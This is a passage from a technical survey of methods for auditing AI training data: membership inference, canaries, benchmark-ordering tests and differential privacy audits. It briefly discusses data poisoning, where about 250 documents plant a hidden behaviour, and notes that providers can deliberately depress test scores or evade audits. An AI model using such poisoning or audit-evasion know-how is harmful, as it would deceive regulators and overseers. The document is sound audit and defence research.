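A new processor design could help, but it would have to overcome a trade-off between encryption strength and memory capacity. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The makers weakened the encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers, the capacity that large audits need. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through an update. Applications can add their own protections, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive.

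Revoking keys, the normal response to a security flaw, works poorly here because the affected machines were already up to date and nobody can tell from a signature whether its key has been stolen. Revocation also invalidates earlier audits. When a chip's maker revokes an outdated firmware version, audit statements signed under that version no longer verify, and Imamura notes that someone then has to repeat the audits on updated machines. A provider would therefore have to keep its corpus as long as anyone relied on the result.

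Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. This makes results harder to forge, but it also makes the secret data more likely to leak, because every enclave holds the data and a break in any one of them exposes all of it. Repeating the audit also offers little protection against a provider that owns all the machines, because the 2025 findings affected both Intel and AMD.

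The more promising remedies control where the machine is. The WireTap researchers advised networks not to trust a machine based on its attestation alone. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now check that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. An auditor could do the same, but someone would have to verify each processor's location and make sure nobody moves or opens the machine later.

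Imamura goes further and recommends that the enclave be hosted by a neutral third party that has no reason to help either side cheat. Cloud companies are natural candidates because they strictly control access to their buildings. A host could forge a result or read the corpus only by attacking its own customer's machine, at great risk to its business.

But finding a neutral host may be difficult. Google and Microsoft rent out suitable machines but also develop AI models, so a rival might not want to send them its training data, and a regulator should not let either company host its own audit. A smaller company or a public computing centre might be more acceptable to both sides, if its physical security is good enough.

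Hosting also works better for the data than for the training. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 40 terabytes of plain text, so a developer could send an encrypted copy to another data centre, where an enclave could check it against the commitment and run the predicate. Moving a training run that occupies thousands of chips is much harder, so the auditor would probably still need a replay or a proof for the training link.

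## Testing the finished model for traces of its training data

All the methods described so far require the provider to take part, by committing to its data, keeping a log, generating a proof or loading a program into an enclave. An auditor can also test the finished model for signs that it learned from particular records. This usually requires only the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, and some online services report them.

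Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a threat to privacy. They tested models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where simply being in the data is sensitive. An auditor can use the same technique to check on a provider.

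### Loss tests and reference models

Training lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting a text) on the records in its training data. The simplest test, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses as an illustration, therefore flags every record whose loss is below a threshold as a member of the training data. The test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

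Raising the threshold raises both rates, so researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random member gets a more suspicious score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A good AUC does not guarantee a good true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which an auditor needs before accusing a company.

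The loss test can mislead because some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A nursery rhyme may have a lower loss than a chemistry paper even if only the paper was in the training data. Some tests correct for this by accounting for how much a program can compress the text, and others use only the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

A better correction is to compare the model with reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known, the auditor trains many such models and records their losses on the text in question. Suppose the results are:

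```
reference models trained with the record:       mean loss 3.10, standard deviation 0.05
reference models trained without the record:    mean loss 3.20, standard deviation 0.05
model under test:                               loss 3.08
```

If the losses in both groups follow a bell curve, a loss of 3.08 is about 16 times as likely for a model trained with the record as for one trained without it.

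### Why early results were misleading

Early studies of language models disagreed sharply. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that existing tests barely beat guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It attributed this to the size of the corpora, since a model typically trains on each record only about once, and to the blurred line between texts inside the corpus and texts outside it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a text outside the corpus can share long passages with texts inside it, and that a lightly edited copy of a text in the corpus no longer matches the original exactly.

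Other studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but in many of them the members and non-members also differed in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members were articles from 2023 or later. Other researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in these articles, with no access to the language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best membership test on the same benchmark. Articles about events in 2023 are easy to tell from older ones, so a test could score well by detecting an article's date.

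To get a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues took a model from partway through its training, using the records it had already trained on as members and the records still to come as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data beforehand, so the two groups differed only by chance. Six published tests, run on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, reached an AUC of at most 0.513, not significantly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 1,000 records in each group, the experiment could have missed a very small effect, but an effect that small would not help an auditor.

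These tests did not involve training reference models, so stronger tests might succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on its data once. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to test. Repeated training on the same data made the attack more successful, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

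Even LiRA's most confident verdicts were often wrong. Of the 1,000 records it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. Guessing would have got about 500 wrong. For many records, changing only the random order of the training data could also flip the verdict. No outside auditor could use this method on a frontier model, because that would mean training 128 copies of the model.

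### One document is hard, a collection is easier

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, with real documents inserted. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from these insertions, so it served as a nearly ideal reference.

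For documents the model had trained on just once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test detected only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. Short texts such as forum posts were much easier to detect than research papers, for which the rate was still only 12.5%. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

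A negative result from such a test is almost no evidence that a document was absent from the training data. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a document was included. If a test with a true-positive rate of 8.8% and a false-positive rate of 1% does not flag it, the chance falls only to 48%. A positive result raises it to 90%, but only because the auditor was already suspicious. If the auditor screens a large set of documents and only 0.2% of them were in the training data, more than 99 in 100 flags from the basic test are false.

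Repetition made single documents far easier to detect. The figures below are for research papers, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Copies in the training data | Members detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Each row for repeated papers is based on only about 100 pairs, so the figures are imprecise, but the trend is clear. This kind of test is much better suited to a popular novel that is on hundreds of websites than to a patient's record that appears once.

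*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests that use no specially trained reference models, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and one of them, based on how well the text compresses, was among the simplest. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but was no better at 32 billion. Unlike Banaei and colleagues, the researchers did not match the documents on difficulty, which may be why they got higher scores.

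The prospects are better when the question is about a collection, such as a newspaper's archive. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents into one verdict. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argued that membership inference does work on language models, but only when the auditor tests multiple documents together. How many documents it takes depends on *d*, the average difference between a member and its matched non-member, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For an 80% chance of detection at a false-positive rate of 5%, the number of pairs is roughly

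```
n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²
```

Banaei and colleagues measured *d* = 0.71, so 13 pairs are enough. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be more suitable for an accusation, and at that rate the same formula gives 31 pairs. A poorer reference model increases the number of pairs needed. With an earlier public version of OLMo as the reference, the researchers needed 87 pairs even at the 5% rate.

After all the later training stages that turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained. But a provider can deliberately weaken such traces by training with differential privacy.

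### The unknown false-positive rate

All these error rates come from experiments in which the researchers knew what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish such rates for a commercial model. To know how often the test would give a false positive, the auditor has to know how the model would have behaved if the provider had trained it without the text. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without the text. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the computation.

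Researchers have compared the suspect text with texts published after the provider finished collecting data, but the test may then only be detecting the difference in dates, as with the WikiMIA benchmark. They have also compared texts from just before and just after that cutoff, which look much more alike. However, this comparison doesn't test older texts, and the provider may have collected the source in question long before its official cutoff.

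In dataset inference, an author compares a published text with drafts that never left the author's computer. If the model predicts the published version better, the provider presumably trained on it. But the published version may be easier to predict simply because it is more polished. Zhang and colleagues also found that publishing a text changes the rest of the web, which the model learns from too. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the published book better than a version with the name changed, because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter.

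The experiment with OLMo shows how large this kind of error can be. The model became better at predicting research papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted into its training data, because they had inserted many similar ones. This side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. When they compared 13 papers that had not been in the training data with forum posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers does not help, because the bias is the same for all of them.

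The argument is strongest against treating a membership test as proof in court. A regulator can act without proof, and a suspicious result could be a good reason to demand documents from the provider. The argument is also weaker for open models such as OLMo, where outsiders can rerun part of the training. But such tests are least necessary for these models, because anyone can read their training data.

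### Random canaries and natural identifiers

Zhang and colleagues show that a publisher can solve the problem by introducing randomness before the provider collects the data. The publisher uses a canary, a randomly generated record planted in the data:

1. It writes a list of 1,000 random strings and draws one by lot.
2. It hides that string in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it.
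3. When a new model comes out, it computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them.

If the provider did not train on the pages, the draw cannot have affected the model. Whatever order the model puts the strings in, the published one is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so it comes first with a probability of 1 in 1,000. More generally, for a list of *N* strings,

```
chance that the published string is among the top k  ≤  k / N
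```

This holds for any model, and the publisher doesn't need to know anything about the provider's data or methods. It doesn't matter if some strings are easier for the model to predict than others, because the publisher chose blindly.

The guarantee holds only if the draw is truly random and the string does not influence other texts the way Harry Potter's name did. Hidden gibberish meets the second condition fairly well. To prove that the draw was random, the publisher should commit to the whole list in advance, since otherwise it could pick weak alternatives after seeing the model. It also has to count its attempts, because each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. A publisher that tests 50 unrelated models against a list of 1,000 strings has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a longer list lowers that chance.

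Canaries are a good way to prove that a model was trained on data without consent, but only for publishers who planted them in advance. A provider can filter out random strings, and a string that appears once may leave too faint a trace to rank first among the strings tested. If the published string ranks 400th, the publisher has learned very little about whether the model was trained on it.

In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) test models using strings that some training data already contain. These are hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses, which are common in computer code and forum posts. Because their format is known, an auditor can generate any number of fake identifiers and check whether the model ranks the real ones higher. The method works on models that already exist and is also useful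 for auditing differential privacy.

Rossi and colleagues took 100 real identifiers from each dataset and generated 127 fakes for each identifier. They flagged a dataset as training data if the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the data had not been in the training set, was below 0.01. The test correctly flagged all 31 combinations of a model and a dataset it had trained on, and none of the seven combinations with held-out data. However, a test that wrongly flagged held-out data 10% of the time would still pass all seven of those checks almost half the time.

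The fakes also have to match the format of the real identifiers exactly. When the researchers generated fakes that differed in details such as capital letters, the test produced false positives. An identifier may also exist in several places. If a hash from one company's code was also on a public forum, a positive result would not show which copy the provider had used.

### Watermarks and verbatim copying

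A watermark spreads a random signal through the wording of a text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then has a language model write or rewrite the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to use more green words. To test a suspect model, the publisher has it generate text and counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

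The publisher needs only the model's output to do this, so it can test a service that reveals no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the signal is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. That share is plausible for a small fine-tuning set, but 5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published. Many authors would also object to letting software choose their words.

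The clearest evidence that a long passage was in the training data is that the model reproduces it word for word. If the prompt was short and the text could have continued in many ways, chance is not a serious explanation. The New York Times used this kind of evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But most training records leave no such trace. Hayes and colleagues examined the 713 training records that LiRA, a test for whether a record was in the training data, had correctly placed among its top 1,000. They calculated that even the easiest one to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

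### Does the model favour a benchmark's published order?

For benchmark contamination, the randomness can come from the order of the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that most benchmarks are files of unrelated questions in no particular order. Without training on the file, a model should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on it may do so because it has memorised which question follows which.

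Five questions can be arranged in 120 ways, so an uncontaminated model would rank the published order first with a probability of 1 in 120. A real benchmark has far too many possible orders to try them all, and comparing the published order with 99 random ones could never give a p-value below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group they calculate

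```
s = log-probability in the published order - average log-probability in shuffled orders
```

and then use a standard statistical test (a t-test) to check whether the average of *s* over all the groups is above zero. This is more sensitive because many small differences in the same direction add up.

To see how much contamination the test could detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmarks. Some of the results were:

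| Benchmark | Questions | Copies in the training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.00000000002 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0000000000003 |

The test missed every benchmark that appeared only once in the training data. In a further experiment, reliable detection required about four copies. Oren and colleagues also tested public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which they warn is borderline after so many tests.

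The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. A model can predict numbered questions, or questions grouped by topic, more easily in their original order even if it never trained on them. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in the MMLU benchmark because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. They recommend that benchmark creators shuffle a benchmark before publishing it and state that they have done so.

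This problem makes some later results hard to interpret. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in every model except one version of Gemma. One of them, XQuAD, lists questions about the same paragraph together, so even a model that wasn't trained on it might favour the published order. In contrast, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on a set of 520 harmful requests and found no significant preference for the published order in any of them.

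*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) combined the ordering test with two other checks to select uncontaminated model-benchmark pairs from 14 models and four benchmarks, but the ordering test can't show that a model is clean. It misses single copies and reworded questions, and it finds nothing if the provider's software splits a benchmark into separate questions and shuffles them before training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that detectors also cannot certify that a model will stay clean, since the provider may train it further after the test.

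A negative result is more useful if the auditor knows how much contamination the method would have caught. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated a different measure on 74 models, most of them deliberately contaminated by known amounts, before applying it to 47 public models. It found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed the models' ranking. The calibration covers only the types of contamination the researchers tried.

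The regulator with 500 unpublished questions is well placed to use the ordering test. It can shuffle the file itself, which makes the guarantee valid, and the only help it needs from the developer is access to token probabilities. A very low p-value would be strong evidence that the file had leaked into the training data. But the test would probably miss a single copy, as it did with OpenbookQA, which also had 500 questions.

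### Estimating properties of the whole corpus

Some audit questions are about proportions, such as the share of women among the patients in a medical dataset. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) shows two ways outsiders can estimate such shares from a fine-tuned language model. In the first, the auditor has the model generate many texts and counts how many have the property in question. In the second, the auditor fine-tunes several models on data with known shares and measures how often each one uses certain words. The auditor then trains another model to estimate the share from these word frequencies, and applies it to the word frequencies of the provider's model.

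Counting generated texts involves two kinds of error. With 1,000 texts and a true share near one half, the sampling error is about three percentage points, and generating more texts reduces it. The second error arises because the model may not write in the same proportions as its training data. A larger sample can't fix that, and later training may make it worse. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that alignment, which is further training to make a model behave as its developers want, protects against this kind of inference. That is good for the patients' privacy, but it means an auditor can't rely on the method for a finished chatbot.

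Sampling a model's output cannot rule out rare content in its training data. If none of 1,000 generated texts is about weapons, the auditor can be 95% confident that such texts make up less than 0.3% of what the model writes. Even if the corpus had the same proportions, a corpus of a billion documents could contain up to nearly three million about weapons.

An auditor looking for dangerous content can ask the model questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data did worse on questions about dangerous biology than models trained on unfiltered data, so low scores are some evidence that a corpus contains little dangerous content. But a provider can also lower the scores by training the model to refuse or to answer badly, and a high score doesn't show which documents the knowledge came from. Poisoning is usually even harder to test for, because a membership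 test needs a suspect record, and the auditor doesn't know which records the attacker planted or what would trigger the hidden behaviour.

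## Differential privacy and how it is audited

An auditor can use a membership test to check only for records they already suspect. With differential privacy (DP), the provider instead trains the model in a way that keeps any single record from changing it much.

The definition compares what a procedure does on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as a training run, and let *D* and *D'* be the two datasets. *M* satisfies (epsilon, delta)-DP if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

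```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^epsilon × Pr[M(D') is in S] + delta
```

With an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible delta, one record can make an outcome at most 1.1 times as likely. With an epsilon of 1 the factor is 2.7, and with 8 it is nearly 3,000. Delta is a small allowance added to this limit on the outcome's probability. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives one divided by the number of records as a popular choice. That is generous, because if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with that delta and an epsilon of zero.

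Developers usually train neural networks this way with a method called DP-SGD. At each step, the provider computes the gradient separately for each record in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit. It adds the gradients up, adds random noise to the sum, and divides by the batch size. Suppose the model has one weight, the limit is 2, and three records have gradients of −8, 2 and 1:

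```
shrink to the limit:    -2, 2, 1
add up:                 1
add random noise:       1 + 1.4 = 2.4
divide by three:        0.8
```

Removing any one record now changes the sum by at most 2, and noise of about that size hides the change. Each step still leaks a little, so epsilon grows with the number of steps. The provider calculates the total epsilon from the noise level, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps.

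DP comes up in three quite different ways in audits of hidden data:

- A provider may claim to have trained with a certain epsilon, and an auditor may want to check the claim.
- A provider may offer DP as protection against bad records, on the grounds that a few of them can't change the model much.
- The parties may add noise to an audit's answers so that the answers don't expose anyone's record.

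### Testing a claimed epsilon

To check the claim, the auditor can turn membership inference into a measurement. The provider trains many models, half of them with a particular canary in the data and half without. For each model, a test guesses whether the canary was in the data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the test answers "present", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same share for models trained without it. The two kinds of model come from neighbouring datasets, so the definition applies to the outcome "the test answers present":

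```
TPR  ≤  e^epsilon × FPR + delta
(TPR - delta) / FPR  ≤  e^epsilon
epsilon  ≥  ln((TPR - delta) / FPR)
```

If the TPR is 0.20, the FPR is 0.01 and delta is negligible, epsilon must be at least ln(20), or about 3.0. A provider's claim that epsilon is 1 would then be false, because an epsilon of 1 allows a TPR of at most 0.027 at that FPR. A claim that epsilon is 8 would be consistent with these rates.

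*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) adds a corresponding bound based on the test's "absent" answers, which here is only ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.2. The auditor uses the higher of the two bounds.

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of models, so luck could account for part of the result. To allow for this, *Canaries in the Bank* replaces the TPR with the lowest value consistent with the data and the FPR with the highest. The table shows the effect when the observed rates are always 20% and 1%, with 95% confidence overall:

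| Models of each kind | "Present" with the canary | "Present" without it | Epsilon is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2.8 |

Even if a test guesses right for all 1,000 models of each kind, this method proves only that epsilon is at least 5.6, because a true FPR of 0.3% could still produce no false positives in 1,000 tries. Refuting a claim that epsilon is 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind. An auditor who tries several canaries must widen the margins further. *Canaries in the Bank*, for example, has four bounds for each of five canaries, and all 20 share a single 5% chance of error.

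### Many canaries in one training run

Nobody will train a large language model 2,000 times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many observations from a single run:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The provider trains one model on its own data plus the chosen canaries.
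3. The auditor scores every canary by how strongly the model seems to remember it.
4. It guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. It compares the guesses with the coin flips.

If delta is zero, each guess has at most an *e*<sup>epsilon</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>epsilon</sup>) chance of being right, which is 73% for an epsilon of 1. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 guesses right can therefore be 95% confident that epsilon is at least 1.6.

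*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant in which the canaries come in small sets. One canary from each set goes into the training data, and the auditor guesses which one. The variant's designers found that it gave better estimates. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reviews other refinements that use the whole trade-off between the two error rates instead of one point on it.

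*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan et al., 2025) examines how close such audits can come to the true epsilon. The main obstacle is that the canaries interfere with one another. For example, a procedure that publishes the exact number of records in its dataset offers no privacy, because anyone who knows about all the records but one can tell from the total whether the last is there. But if 1,000 canaries are each in or out at random, an auditor who learns from the total that 512 are in can infer almost nothing about any particular one. The auditor's guesses would be right barely more than half the time, so the procedure would look private.

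### Recent audits of language models

Canaries also differ in how easily a model remembers them. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3 12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. They had a language model write 6,000 canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more erratic. They put 3,000 into the training data and held back the rest for comparison. In the main experiments each canary appeared ten times, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data.

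Each canary's score was the increase in its log-probability from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Mitchell and colleagues then expressed the leakage as a single number, *μ*. Distinguishing the inserted canaries from the others is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from when the curves' centres are *μ* standard deviations apart. A *μ* of 1.35 corresponds to a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%.

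The erratic canaries gave the strongest results. Strings of completely random tokens did worse unless they appeared 30 times, so the strangest text isn't always the easiest to detect. When the researchers trained with DP, their canaries still leaked in cases where every older type gave a *μ* below 1.35. An auditor using only the older types would have thought those models much more private than they were.

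They also tested whether a provider could avoid the problem by keeping the model secret and publishing only text it generated. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on these, and looked for the canaries there. The traces were much weaker but still detectable, and in some cases the second model could complete the end of a canary.

### An audit can refute a claim but not certify it

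If an audit's lower bound on epsilon is above the claimed value, the claim is wrong. A low bound may mean that the model is private, or that the canaries were poor or the test was weak. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit that found an epsilon of at least 1.6 for a model with a theoretical upper limit of 8, so the true value could be anywhere between the two. Mitchell and colleagues say that a good audit result is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

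*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger limit for audits that submit datasets to a training service and examine the returned models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, any DP training procedure can be replaced by one that reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key, and no feasible audit of this kind can tell the two apart. A training procedure can therefore pass such an audit without providing any privacy.

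The provider usually has to insert the canaries during training. A dishonest provider could leave them out, and the model would pass because the test would find no trace of them. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trained on the canaries, such as a proof of training on a committed dataset that contains them. The natural identifiers that Rossi and colleagues use don't have to be inserted, but this works only for datasets that already contain such strings.

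Audits still help catch mistakes, since DP-SGD changes the training software in ways that are easy to get wrong. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites Chourasia and colleagues, who examined Apple's DP software and reported that one component ran with the protection switched off.

### Private training on prohibited data

Even a perfectly verified epsilon does not show what is in the data. The definition compares two datasets and does not restrict the contents of either. A developer could train with an epsilon of 0.1 on stolen medical records, weapons recipes and the regulator's 500 benchmark questions, and its DP claim would be true.

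DP can hide evidence that a record was used in training. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible delta, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of absent records can correctly flag at most 1.1% of those present. This protects a patient who wants to stay anonymous, but it also makes it harder for an author to show that a developer used a book without permission. DP doesn't stop the model from learning dangerous facts, because it limits the influence of one record, and thousands of records may contain the same fact.

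### Can DP stop 250 poisoned documents?

If one record can't change a model much, perhaps a few hundred can't either. A natural test case is the roughly 250 poisoned documents that can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model.

Imagine removing the poisoned documents one at a time. Each removal gives a neighbouring dataset, so the definition applies at every step and the factors multiply. For *k* documents, the chance that the model shows the hidden behaviour satisfies

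```
Pr[shown, poisoned data]  ≤  e^(k × epsilon) × Pr[shown, clean data]
                             + delta × (e^(k × epsilon) - 1) / (e^epsilon - 1)
```

This result is known as group privacy. For 250 documents it gives:

| Epsilon for one record | Main factor | Multiplier on delta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>108</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>108</sup> |
| 0.1 | 72 billion | 685 billion |
| 0.01 | 12.2 | 1,113 |
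| 0.001 | 1.3 | 284 |

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour. At an epsilon of 0.01, the main term limits the chance for a model trained on poisoned data to 1.2%. A delta of one in 100,000 adds another 1.1 percentage points to that limit, while a delta of one in a billion adds almost nothing. At an epsilon of 0.1 or 1, the limit is far above 100% and therefore useless. The attack might still fail, since the noise may mask the effect of the poisoned data, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

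The provider could choose a unit larger than a single document. *Canaries in the Bank* treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in the data one user contributed. If the unit were a website, 250 poisoned documents from one site would count as a single change, with a main factor of 2.7 at an epsilon of 1. If an attacker spread the documents across 250 sites, the factor would again be 4 × 10<sup>108</sup>.

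Small values of epsilon also reduce accuracy. Ge and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 92.4% of the test images correctly without DP, 72.2% with an epsilon of 8, and 53.5% with an epsilon of 2. Shamsabadi and colleagues reached much higher accuracy on the same images, 91% at an epsilon of 0.55 and 80% at 0.18. They used a network already trained on public images to turn each photograph into a list of features, then trained only a simple model on these lists with DP. The guarantee doesn't cover the public images or any poison in them. Even an epsilon of 0.18 is 18 times the value needed to bring the factor for 250 documents down to 12.

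### How exact answers expose a record

An audit's answers can also reveal private information, even if the audit uses zero-knowledge proofs or MPC. Suppose an auditor asks how many records in a hospital's training data mention HIV, and the hospital proves that the answer is 1,204. A patient then withdraws consent, the hospital deletes that patient's record, and the auditor repeats the query on the new dataset. The answer is now 1,203, so the auditor learns that the patient's record mentioned HIV, although neither count reveals this by itself.

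Differential privacy prevents an auditor from detecting a single record by comparing two counts. The hospital adds random noise to each count, usually from the Laplace distribution. Noise with a scale of 1/epsilon is enough, because one record changes a count by at most one. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a change of one. The privacy losses add up, so the two answers together have an epsilon of 1. The parties have to agree on a total epsilon in advance, because an auditor who could repeat a query indefinitely would average the noise away.

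However, the same noise stops the auditor from certifying that a count is zero. Suppose the auditor wants to fail a clean dataset no more than 5% of the time. A dataset with one prohibited record is a neighbour of a clean one, so with an epsilon of 0.5 and no delta, the definition gives

```
Pr[fail, one prohibited record]  ≤  e^0.5 × 5%  =  8.2%
```

No choice of noise or threshold can avoid this limit, because an audit that reliably detected a single record would, by definition, not be private at this level.

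Larger numbers of prohibited records are easier to detect. With Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.5, the auditor can fail any dataset with a noisy count above 4.6. This threshold wrongly fails 5% of clean datasets but catches 97% of those with ten prohibited records. The regulator could therefore use a noisy count to find out whether most of its 500 questions had leaked, but not whether a single one had.

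The regulator can reasonably ask for an exact count of benchmark questions in the training data, since no person's privacy depends on it. An exact answer unavoidably conflicts with privacy when the prohibited records are themselves personal, as when a patient wants proof that a hospital has deleted their file. In that case, the answer must go only to someone entitled to know it.

A dishonest provider could also misreport a count and blame the noise, for example by reporting zero when the true count is 10. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a noisy count is correct and that the noise came from the agreed distribution. The noise must also stay secret, since anyone who knew it could subtract it. *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (Pentyala, Railsback et al., 2022) generates the noise inside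 the MPC protocol, so that no party learns it. The paper does this for the weights of a simple medical model trained on two organisations' data, but the same approach would work for a count.

### Proofs that the provider added the noise

Tests on the finished model can't certify an epsilon, so that leaves proving that the provider followed DP-SGD during training. Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, does this with a zero-knowledge proof. The provider announces its epsilon and delta, agrees on the training settings with the auditor and commits to its data. It then proves that it kept every gradient within the agreed size limit, added the right noise and took the agreed number of steps.

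The provider commits to a secret random number, the auditor replies with another, and the software derives all the noise from the two combined. Neither side can control the result, so the provider can't try many sets of random numbers and keep the one that gives the most accurate model. Only the provider knows the result, because an auditor that knew it could remove the noise and learn about the data.

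The proof for the 91% accurate CIFAR-10 model took about 100 hours, though it covered only 225 training steps of logistic regression on the ready-made features. The experiments also don't quite match the formula for epsilon, which assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. The software instead shuffled the records and divided them into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues say this would be easy to fix.

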